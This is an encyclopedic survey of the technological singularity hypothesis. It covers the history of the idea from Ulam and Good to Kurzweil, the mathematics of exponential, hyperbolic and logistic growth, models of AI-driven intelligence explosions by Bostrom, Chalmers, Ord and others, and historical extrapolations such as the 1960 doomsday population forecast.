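# The singularity hypothesis and its critics: forecasting the form of the next technological revolution

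## Technological revolutions, growth curves and the meanings of "singularity"

The singularity hypothesis is a forecast about the next technological revolution. Its proponents expect some quantity, usually the intelligence of machines, to grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in human history. In the best-known version, machines begin to design better machines, which sets off a rapid escalation called an intelligence explosion. The idea took shape in the middle of the twentieth century, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists still dispute it. Some critics expect progress to slow before any explosion. Others expect new machines to spread through the economy over decades, as steam engines and electric motors did. Still others doubt that anyone can predict the form a revolution will take.

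### The form of a revolution and its date

A technological revolution is a cluster of inventions that changes how most people live and work. In the standard cases, farming settled foragers in villages, and steam-powered industry later moved much of the workforce off the land and into factories and towns. Many writers use the term more loosely. *Technological revolution*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, lists the atomic bomb and the internet alongside agriculture. The bomb does not meet the stricter definition, because it transformed war and diplomacy but left most people's working day as it was. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2007), in *Technological revolutions*, argues that such revolutions also reshape culture, and perhaps human nature, and that their long-term effects are hard to predict.

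The form of a revolution is how it unfolds: its speed, its abruptness, where it starts, what limits it and who gains. A forecaster can get the form right and the date wrong, or the reverse. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) forecast both. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, with a trigger that might surprise even the researchers responsible for it. These predictions about form could prove correct even if the change came in 2090.

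Vinge quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 thought it more probable than not that people would build an "ultraintelligent" machine within the twentieth century. No one did, so Good's date was wrong. His claim about what such a machine would do next remained untested, because a forecast of the form a technological revolution will take can be tested only once the revolution happens.

### Growth curves

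Much of the argument over form concerns the shape of the growth curve. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its percentage rate stays constant, and it can be slower than people assume. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. In his second example, intelligence doubles every two years and the same rise takes twenty years, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024.

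Whether exponential growth counts as "accelerating" depends on how one measures growth. In absolute terms, an increase from 1 to 2 equals an increase from 2 to 3, so exponential growth accelerates because the increase in each period is larger than the last. In relative terms, an increase from 1 to 2 equals an increase from 2 to 4, so the growth rate is constant. Thorstad observes that most writers on the intelligence explosion mean growth that is faster than exponential.

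Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. The most extreme well-known variety is hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes so much less time than the last that the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. To show how strong an assumption such growth is, Thorstad cites a 2014 model by Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

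Economists often write all of these curves as one equation, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the quantity, k is a constant and the exponent r sets how strongly the present level feeds back into growth. With r = 0 growth is linear, with r = 1 it is exponential, and with any r above 1 it is hyperbolic. Within this family, then, everything faster than an exponential ends in a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Suppose more generally that the quantity grows at a speed f(A). The time it needs to climb a small step dA is dA/f(A), and adding up all the steps gives the time to reach infinity:

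t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level upwards.

If the sum is finite, there is a singularity. The sum is finite for f(A) = A² but not for f(A) = A log A, although growth at the latter speed still eventually overtakes every exponential. A rising percentage growth rate therefore does not prove that a singularity lies ahead. In Ord's example, a capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. It stays finite at every date, even though his formula for it passes a thousandfold within a year.

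Logistic growth begins like an exponential, then flattens towards a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve. The table compares it with the other curves. Each quantity starts at 1 and at first grows about as fast as an exponential that doubles every two years (k is about 0.35 per year).

| Curve | Speed of growth | Percentage rate | Time to a thousandfold rise | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | k | falls | about 2,900 years | rises steadily |
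| Exponential | kA | constant | 20 years | finite at every date |
| Super-exponential, no singularity | kA(1 + log A) | rises | 6 years | finite at every date |
| Hyperbolic | kA² | rises | 2.9 years | infinite about a day later |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | kA(1 − A/1,000) | falls to zero | never quite | reaches 500 after 20 years, then levels off |

Some of these curves are hard to tell apart in early data. After ten years the exponential quantity is 32 and the logistic one is 31, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. After twenty years they are 1,024 and 506. Thorstad uses world population as a cautionary case. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the trend, and their curve reached infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, and a little over eight billion people are alive. The United Nations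 projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The hyperbola can still be a useful model even when an extrapolation of this kind fails. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Proponents claim only that the curve might fit well for a while, perhaps across many orders of magnitude, before growth reaches some limit.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

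The idea of history as a curve approaching a vertical line is older than the computer. The American historian Henry Adams measured progress by the coal society burned, and he drew such a curve in a 1909 essay. His formulae put the end point around 2025, according to *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012).

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. The trend seemed to lead to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase of the conversation does not mention intelligent machines.

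Good (1965) introduced intelligent machines into the discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity, and reasoned that it could therefore design machines better than itself. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Vinge joined the two ideas. He thought von Neumann had meant normal progress, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. It might arise in computers, in large networks, in people closely linked to machines or through biology. He expected any of these routes to lead to a point at which "our models must be discarded". He called the process an "exponential runaway", though he also expected each new generation of minds to arrive in less time than the last, which suggests faster-than-exponential growth.

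Vinge thought that without superhuman minds, people would get only a "glut of technical riches". This is close to post-scarcity, in which most goods are so cheap that people need not work to have them. A society might reach post-scarcity without a singularity.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He extrapolated long trends in computing and other technologies to predict the event for around 2045, and called it a "rupture in the fabric of human history" (quoted by Eden and colleagues). He did not mean a singularity in the mathematical sense. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec (cited by Ord), he preferred an equation of the A log A type because it avoids the vertical line, and he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

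Eden and colleagues think the word comes less from mathematics than from the physics of black holes, where density becomes infinite at the centre and nothing inside the event horizon around it is visible from outside. This explanation fits Vinge, who had compared the transition to the centre of a black hole in 1983, better than it fits von Neumann. He was talking to another mathematician in the 1950s, and both would have known "essential singularity" as a standard term in the theory of complex functions for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value.

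### Three claims that can conflict

"Singularity" had come to mean so many things that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superhuman AI, wrote an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) to separate its uses. He credited Vinge with coining the term, overlooking Ulam, but his classification has lasted better than that attribution. He described three schools of thought, each with a moderate core claim and a strong one.

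The school of accelerating change, to which he assigned Kurzweil, starts from the observation that new technology speeds up further technological development. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago, so people who expect the future to change at the pace they have experienced will underestimate it. The school's strong claim is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict with fair precision when artificial intelligence will arrive.

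Vinge's event horizon school holds that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that a world with better minds in it would differ in kind from the present one. In the strong version, nothing about that world can be predicted. Predicting the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would require playing chess at its level, and by the same reasoning nobody can predict what a smarter-than-human mind would do.

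Yudkowsky placed himself, with Good, in the intelligence explosion school. On this view, intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. Progress would then move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and produce superintelligence, minds far more powerful than human ones, before reaching any physical limit.

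The three core claims are compatible and lend one another some support, but the strong claims conflict. A forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. A believer in the strict event horizon would object that nobody can make predictions about that period, and a believer in the explosion would object that the old doubling time will not hold once faster minds design the chips. The horizon and the explosion also conflict, although Yudkowsky gives no example. Anyone who expects a rapid ascent to superintelligence has already predicted something about what lies past the horizon.

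Evidence for one of these claims can therefore count against another. If computing power kept growing at its old exponential rate for decades after machines took over chip design, that would vindicate Kurzweil's smooth curves and be strong evidence against an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky was more critical of an older definition from the Extropians, a transhumanist group, who placed the singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. This moment is the midpoint of a logistic curve, and he objected that nothing interesting follows from reaching it.

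### The definition in three parts

Five years later, Eden and colleagues identified two features that the rival accounts shared, acceleration and discontinuity, and treated any text with both as being about a technological singularity. Thorstad builds on their work but counts three components of a singularity hypothesis: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. He includes the quantity because acceleration has to be the acceleration of something. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, also lists three components, but adds superintelligence to acceleration and discontinuity. This rules out a purely economic singularity, which Thorstad's general scheme would admit.

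Writers have proposed many quantities as the one that grows in a singularity, including computations per second per dollar, economic output and the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. Thorstad chooses the general intelligence of artificial agents, which grows through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. This choice excludes another scenario that Eden and colleagues found being called a singularity, in which people enhance their own minds and bodies until they become a posthuman species.

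Intelligence has no agreed unit, and the choice of unit affects the shape of the curve. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. Elo ratings rise with the logarithm of the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds themselves. A finite-time singularity is less sensitive to such choices, because if a quantity becomes infinite by some date, so does its logarithm.

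Thorstad takes the singularity hypothesis to require sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth that raises intelligence by several orders of magnitude. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

"Discontinuity" is the loosest of the three terms. It refers to a break in how people live or in who controls their future, and such a break could follow from a smooth curve. Published accounts put its length anywhere from a few hours to several decades, and at the longer end the Industrial Revolution would also qualify. Someone can accept the rest of the hypothesis and still reject the discontinuity. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose position Eden describes, agrees that change is accelerating and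 that superintelligence may emerge, but he sees no reason to rank that step above earlier ones on the scale of cosmic history.

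## The argument that self-improving machines would set off an explosion

Few people dispute that machines can help build better machines. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades without setting off an explosion. An explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one large enough, or quick enough, for progress to feed on itself. Proponents have tried since 1965 to work out how large or quick those improvements would need to be.

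### From Good's inference to Bostrom's ratio

Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good's ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the engineers who built it. It could therefore design a machine better than any they could build, and so better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

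This inference implies that machines would keep improving, but not by how much or how fast. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third is 5 percent better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine surpasses its designer, yet none is more than about 21 percent better than the first. Or suppose that every machine is twice as good as the last but takes a century to build. Improvement would then have no limit, but nobody alive at the start would see an explosion.

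Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, dealt with speed in a 1985 paper on the time scale of artificial intelligence. In his model, as Ord presents it, computing speeds have been doubling at regular intervals under human engineers, a version of Moore's law. AI systems then take over the engineering. Their first doubling takes two years. They now run on computers twice as fast, so they get through the same amount of work in one year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The total time is

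2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and infinitely many doublings fit inside it. These digital engineers never become cleverer. They only think faster, which is why Chalmers later called such a process a speed explosion and distinguished it from an explosion of intelligence.

Moravec found that a singularity does not require machine speeds to double with each generation. If the nth generation of machines runs n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity.

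In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers argued that people will build human-level AI, that this will lead to AI somewhat above the human level, and that this in turn will lead to superintelligence. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for the later ones. He also made an exception for anything that might stop capable systems from using their abilities, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to proceed.

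To explain how AI would get past the human level, Chalmers supposed that people would create it by an extendible method, meaning one they can improve to get more intelligent systems. The makers of a learning program, for example, can give it more computing power or a better learning rule. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot adjust it to produce ever cleverer children.

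To get from there to superintelligence, Chalmers relied on his "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its maker can design another that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on, the gains cannot shrink, and after 73 generations intelligence has risen a thousandfold. On his account, the argument holds even if intelligence is not a single quantity, as long as some capacity amplifies itself in this way and other capacities people care about rise with it.

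Bostrom put effort and difficulty into one formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which intelligence I rises equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O / R.

Optimization power, O, is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance, R, is the system's resistance to improvement. The effort comes from the machine itself, the project that builds it and researchers elsewhere. The machine's share grows as it becomes more capable. Once it contributes more than everyone else together, a point Bostrom calls the crossover, every gain in intelligence substantially raises the effort available for the next.

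Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might well be low near the human level. A system that had just learned to read well could absorb whole libraries, and its owners could quickly run it on more existing hardware. A single missing insight might also have been holding back an otherwise finished design.

His dates come from an illustration. Outside researchers apply a constant effort c, and intelligence doubles every 18 months as a result. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls in step with rising intelligence, so R = 1/I and dI/dt = cI. Bostrom then adds the machine's own effort, which he sets equal to its intelligence:

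dI/dt = (c + I) I.

At the crossover, I equals c, and the machine has doubled the total effort. Solving the equation from there gives the dates that Thorstad cites, with intelligence becoming infinite after 18 months, the same as its doubling time before the crossover. If intelligence had been doubling every ten years, the same equation would put the singularity ten years after the crossover. The speed of Bostrom's explosion therefore comes from the pace of progress he assumed beforehand, and its shape comes from the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling. Thorstad objects that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough evidence for growth on this scale.

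### The growth equation

Recent models replace "recalcitrance" with quantities that economists have tried to measure. They borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. In the form in which Ord gives it,

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The level of technology; in the AI models, the computational efficiency of AI software |
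| dA/dt | The speed at which A rises |
| δ | The productivity of each researcher |
| L | The amount of research labour |
| λ | How well research divides among many workers. It is at most 1, and below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work (the "stepping-on-toes" effect) |
| β | How quickly new ideas become harder to find as A rises (the "fishing-out" effect). It is above zero |

With a fixed number of human researchers, A grows more slowly than an exponential, because the exponent 1 − β is less than 1. Jones attributed steady growth to a growing population, which supplies more researchers. A grows at a constant percentage rate if β times that rate equals λ times the growth rate of L. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, the research workforce has to grow by 4 percent a year to keep A growing by 2 percent.

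AI changes the picture because software can supply the labour. If AI systems do research as well as people, the amount of research labour is L = C·A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Doubling either the number of chips or the efficiency of the software doubles the number of digital researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

A now affects its own growth in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones harder or easier, as before, and they also determine how many researchers are at work. If C stays fixed, growth follows the familiar equation dA/dt = kA^r, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential when λ equals β and reaches a singularity in finite time when λ is larger than β.

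In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson restate this condition in a form researchers can try to measure. They ask whether each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. To see that this is the same condition, take λ = 1. In the long run, A is then proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β, so a β of 0.5 gives two doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort, while a β of 2 gives only half a doubling. Eth and Davidson also explain why an explosion might not have to wait for new hardware. Chip factories take years to build, but a company can install better software on chips it already owns.

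Solomonoff's and Bostrom's models are extreme cases of this equation. Both men assume that constant effort sustains exponential progress (β = 0) and that doubling the labour doubles the work done (λ = 1), so the exponent r is 2. Jones's theory requires β to be above zero, and Ord points out that Moore's law has itself needed growing amounts of labour and capital. In this equation, however, any exponent above 1 is enough for an explosion.

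A worked example shows how sensitive the outcome is to the exponent r. Let A start at 1 and grow at dA/dt = 0.5·A^r per year. Setting λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 gives r = 1.2, and swapping the two values gives r = 0.8.

| Exponent r | A after t years | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Thousandfold rise | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | (1 − 0.1t)^(−5) | 1.3 years | 4.5 months | 7.5 years | infinite at year 10 |
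| 1.0 | e^(0.5t) | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 13.8 years | finite at every date |
| 0.8 | (1 + 0.1t)^5 | 1.5 years | 5.2 years | 29.8 years | finite at every date |

After one year A is 1.69, 1.65 or 1.61, a difference too small to detect with rough measurements. After five years it is 32, 12 or 7.6. With r = 1.2, A passes a thousand after about seven and a half years and a million less than two years later. With r = 0.8, AI does all the research and improves itself without end, but the percentage growth rate falls every year.

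### More than one loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state the condition without relying on one formula. They call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power. Their test uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. They trace every route by which algorithmic efficiency affects its own rate of improvement, multiply the elasticities along each route and add the products. Progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1.

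Suppose that a 1 percent rise in efficiency directly speeds up further improvements by 0.3 percent. It also raises the capabilities of AI systems by 1 percent, and the more capable systems speed up improvements by another 0.5 percent. The total is 0.3 + (1 × 0.5) = 0.8, and progress gradually slows, as in the bottom row of the table. If the more capable systems added 0.9 percent instead of 0.5, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate.

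For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if AI took over all AI research and every generation improved on the last, growth could still fade because ideas became harder to find or a scarce input slowed the loop. The elasticities may also change as progress continues, so an acceleration could begin and then die away.

AI could speed up more than software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software helps engineers design better chips, which run more digital researchers, so C rises along with A. There is also an economic loop, in which AI raises output, which funds more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive if the technological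 and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so a software loop too weak to explode by itself could still contribute to an explosion.

In the column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that AI would need to automate only 13 percent of the tasks in every sector to set off explosive growth in this model. Automating 8 percent would double long-run growth. A task in hardware research counts for about ten times as much as a task in the production of final goods, because returns to research have historically diminished much less in hardware than in other sectors. In one simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years.

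Those numbers depend heavily on how the model combines the work of people and machines. It uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. If AI performs 13 percent of the tasks in a bundle, each tenfold increase in AI labour raises the bundle's output by about 35 percent, even when the number of people doing the other tasks stays the same. In a real firm, the tasks that only people can do might limit the output of the whole bundle. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but their six-year figure leaves them out. They argue that growth could still explode if AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough. They add that an economy barely above the threshold might need many decades to reach its singularity. The 13 percent figure therefore marks the point at which growth changes shape, but does not predict when a singularity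 would occur.

### The time each round takes

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, a person or machine has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. When he includes it in the equations, singularities become much harder to produce.

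If each round in the worked example with r = 1.2 takes one year, AI systems work at the level of the last finished version until the next is ready. A rises from 1 to 1.5 in the first year and to 2.3 in the second. At year 10, when the continuous equation gives infinity, A is about 370, and it passes a thousand a little more than a year later. Annual growth climbs from 50 percent in the first year to more than 160 percent in the eleventh, so the growth is super-exponential, but A remains finite at every date. This would be true even with stronger feedback, because only a finite number of rounds fits into any finite period and each round adds a finite amount.

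To reach infinity by a definite date, a process needs infinitely many rounds before that date. Ord proves exactly when this produces a singularity. Let T_n be the time that the nth round takes and ΔA_n the gain that it brings. There is a singularity if and only if

T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite, and

ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … is infinite.

He calls the requirement on times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Solomonoff's model meets it because his doublings take four years in total. Generation times can shrink towards zero and still fail the condition. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … years, for example, shrink so slowly that their total grows without limit. The requirement on gains is much easier to meet. Gains can stay the same in every round, or even shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

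A process must meet both conditions to have a singularity, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but there is no singularity because the rounds do not shorten fast enough. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, yet there is a singularity. If A starts at 1, the first process takes just over two years to reach a number with 620 digits, while the second takes about a century to reach its singularity. The presence of a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how soon growth would change anything in practice.

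Ord also considers a continuous version of the loop, since AI companies run many projects at once and improvements might arrive in a steady stream instead of in jumps. In this version, the present speed of progress depends on the level of capability a fixed time ago, and this delay still prevents a singularity. Falling doubling times do not indicate a singularity either. If each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, the doubling time can fall to zero while every round still takes a year.

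The argument then depends on whether generation times could approach zero. Eth and Davidson consider AI systems that speed up the training of their own successors, which would shorten each generation. They do not suggest that the gains could continue for ever, and Ord expects generation times to reach a floor. He notes that loops of self-improvement differ greatly in length. Inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text, takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software through which it plans and uses tools, in seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the whole, and a fixed model that kept rewriting its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements.

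On this view, an intelligence explosion would normally take the form of super-exponential growth without a singularity. The claim that a floor exists is a judgement about the physical world, not a result of the theorem. It is plausible because experiments, training runs and chip production all take time, even when the thinking behind them takes none.

### From human speed to a plateau

Progress could still be very fast if generation time had a minimum. If no doubling in Solomonoff's model can take less than a month, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each one after that takes a month. At the end of year 4, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, computers are 64 times as fast as they were at the start, and a year later they are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start.

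Ord sketches the likely course of such an explosion in four phases, which he numbers from zero:

- Phase 0: people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more and more of the work. Rounds become shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
- Phase 2: generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at the pace of machines.
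- Phase 3: capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve bends into the upper part of an S.

The sequence rests on the assumption that each round multiplies capability by roughly the same factor. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth in phase 2 would be linear. The height of the ceiling is also uncertain. Ord points to several ceilings below the limits of intelligence itself, including the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow. Two explosions that began with different technologies could therefore end at very different levels. Writers on the subject sometimes assume instead that an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then reason about its product as if it were a perfectly rational mind.

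Proponents can accept most of this. Good and Chalmers concluded that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, and exponential growth at machine speed would have that result if it lasted long enough. Nor would the process be safe just because the curve never became vertical. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, every year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. But a proponent who could show that growth would be hyperbolic would not have to ask how far the explosion would go, because hyperbolic growth would pass every level before a fixed date unless the model failed first. Without hyperbolic growth, the outcome depends on how short the rounds become, how much each one adds and where the ceiling lies.

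### Efficiency and intelligence

The quantity A in the growth equation is the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many digital researchers, each about as able as before. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. A laboratory with a million competent physicists could run many experiments, but it might still have nobody able to notice that they are all working on the wrong question.

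Cunningham and colleagues build this distinction into their model. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match its skill at predicting text by a factor of 700. That gain makes GPT-2 much cheaper to train, but it leads to a more intelligent system only if developers use the saved computing power to train a better model and extra computing power still improves models. If capabilities had a hard ceiling, efficiency could keep accelerating once AI reached it without making AI any more capable.

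Greater efficiency may also improve some abilities much more than others. Much recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make present methods work on tasks whose output nobody can score cleanly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as skill at optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. An acceleration in narrow capabilities might have little effect outside the laboratory. Chalmers's argument allowed for this problem by requiring that growth in the self-amplifying capacity also increase other important capacities, but the growth equation includes no such link.

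The usual defence of an efficiency model is that it understates what would happen. Digital researchers could work on making AI more intelligent as well as cheaper to run, and would presumably do so whenever it brought larger gains. Ord accepts this and treats the model as something of a lower bound on the growth of digital labour. Forecasting how intelligence would grow, however, would require an equation for how intelligence itself responds to research, and he considers the modelling of an actual intelligence explosion an important gap in existing work.

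## The argument from accelerating growth through history

Growth equations can show how strong the feedback in AI research would have to be to cause an explosion, but nobody can yet measure that feedback in machines that do all the research themselves. Some forecasters therefore look to the past. People have always used old inventions to make new ones. If this feedback speeds up growth, the record of the last few thousand years should show growth accelerating, and a revolution in machine intelligence would continue a very old trend.

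### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil gives the broadest version of the argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He reasons that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the methods for creating the next, so the pace rises. He treats the evolution of life and the growth of technology as one such process. The first cells took billions of years to develop, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands. By the year 1000 a fundamental change of method took a century or two, and by 2001 it took only a few years.

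Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling about every ten years, and that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. A fixed ten-year doubling would give only about 15,000. His figure is higher because he expects the doubling time to shrink. But progress has no agreed unit, and lists of milestones tend to be crowded near the present because people know recent inventions in more detail than old ones.

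Kurzweil's evidence from computing is stronger, because anyone can measure calculations per second and look up prices. He plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. The computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law covers only the last part of this record. Before integrated circuits, engineers used mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors, moving to a new method each time the old one reached its limits. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and a new method to take over.

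Kurzweil attaches two dates to the trend. In remarks that appear in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects an AI to be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, an event he calls the Singularity. According to the Hungarian news site itmania.hu (2026), he still held to both dates in September 2026 but spoke of a millionfold increase.

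Kurzweil bases the later date on the price of computation. As *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning, a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ operations per second by the mid-2040s, and the computing capacity that factories add each year would then be a billion times that of all human brains combined. Kurzweil does not explain why the threshold should be a billion rather than a million or a trillion.

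His preferred curve is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. The doublings shorten, but too slowly for the curve ever to become vertical. His 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec turned on this point. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec solved

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at the start,

and found x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 1.1 gives a singularity at t = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 gives one at t = 100. Moravec was surprised at how little it took. Kurzweil's double exponential avoids the problem. In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* he dismisses discussions of infinity as irrelevant. Growth would stay smooth and finite on his account, but too fast for unenhanced people to follow.

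Kurzweil has not always kept to this curve. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess discusses his claim that progress would double in fourteen years, then again in seven, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit within 28 years, which is a true mathematical singularity. Bess objects that nobody could sustain such growth in practice.

The data on computing show acceleration. *singularity as phase transition* (2011) reports statistical tests on six long trends in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. The tests ruled out a plain exponential in all six cases but did not rule out shrinking doubling times. A hyperbola usually fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential. *Halfway to the Singularity* adds Martin Hilbert and Priscila López's estimates of the world's total computing capacity,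 which rose 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. The doubling time fell from about sixteen months to twelve.

Computing prices have since fallen more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. His curve implied that a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* reads his own data as showing a shortfall of two orders of magnitude, or nearly seven doublings. Engineers found new methods as the old ones aged, but not fast enough to keep shortening the doubling time. Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions also have a mixed record.

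### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960, von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published their forecast in *Science* as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They began from the usual assumption in biology that crowding slows population growth, which leads to a logistic curve. They suspected that humans were an exception. Because people communicate and form coalitions, a larger population might cope better with its environment than a small one, and its growth rate might rise with its size.

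They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that the following formula matched them with a typical error of about 7 percent:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, in the middle of November 2026, and N becomes infinite. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the time remaining until that date halves. The three researchers calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his own time, and Napoleon to within 30. They concluded that people's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

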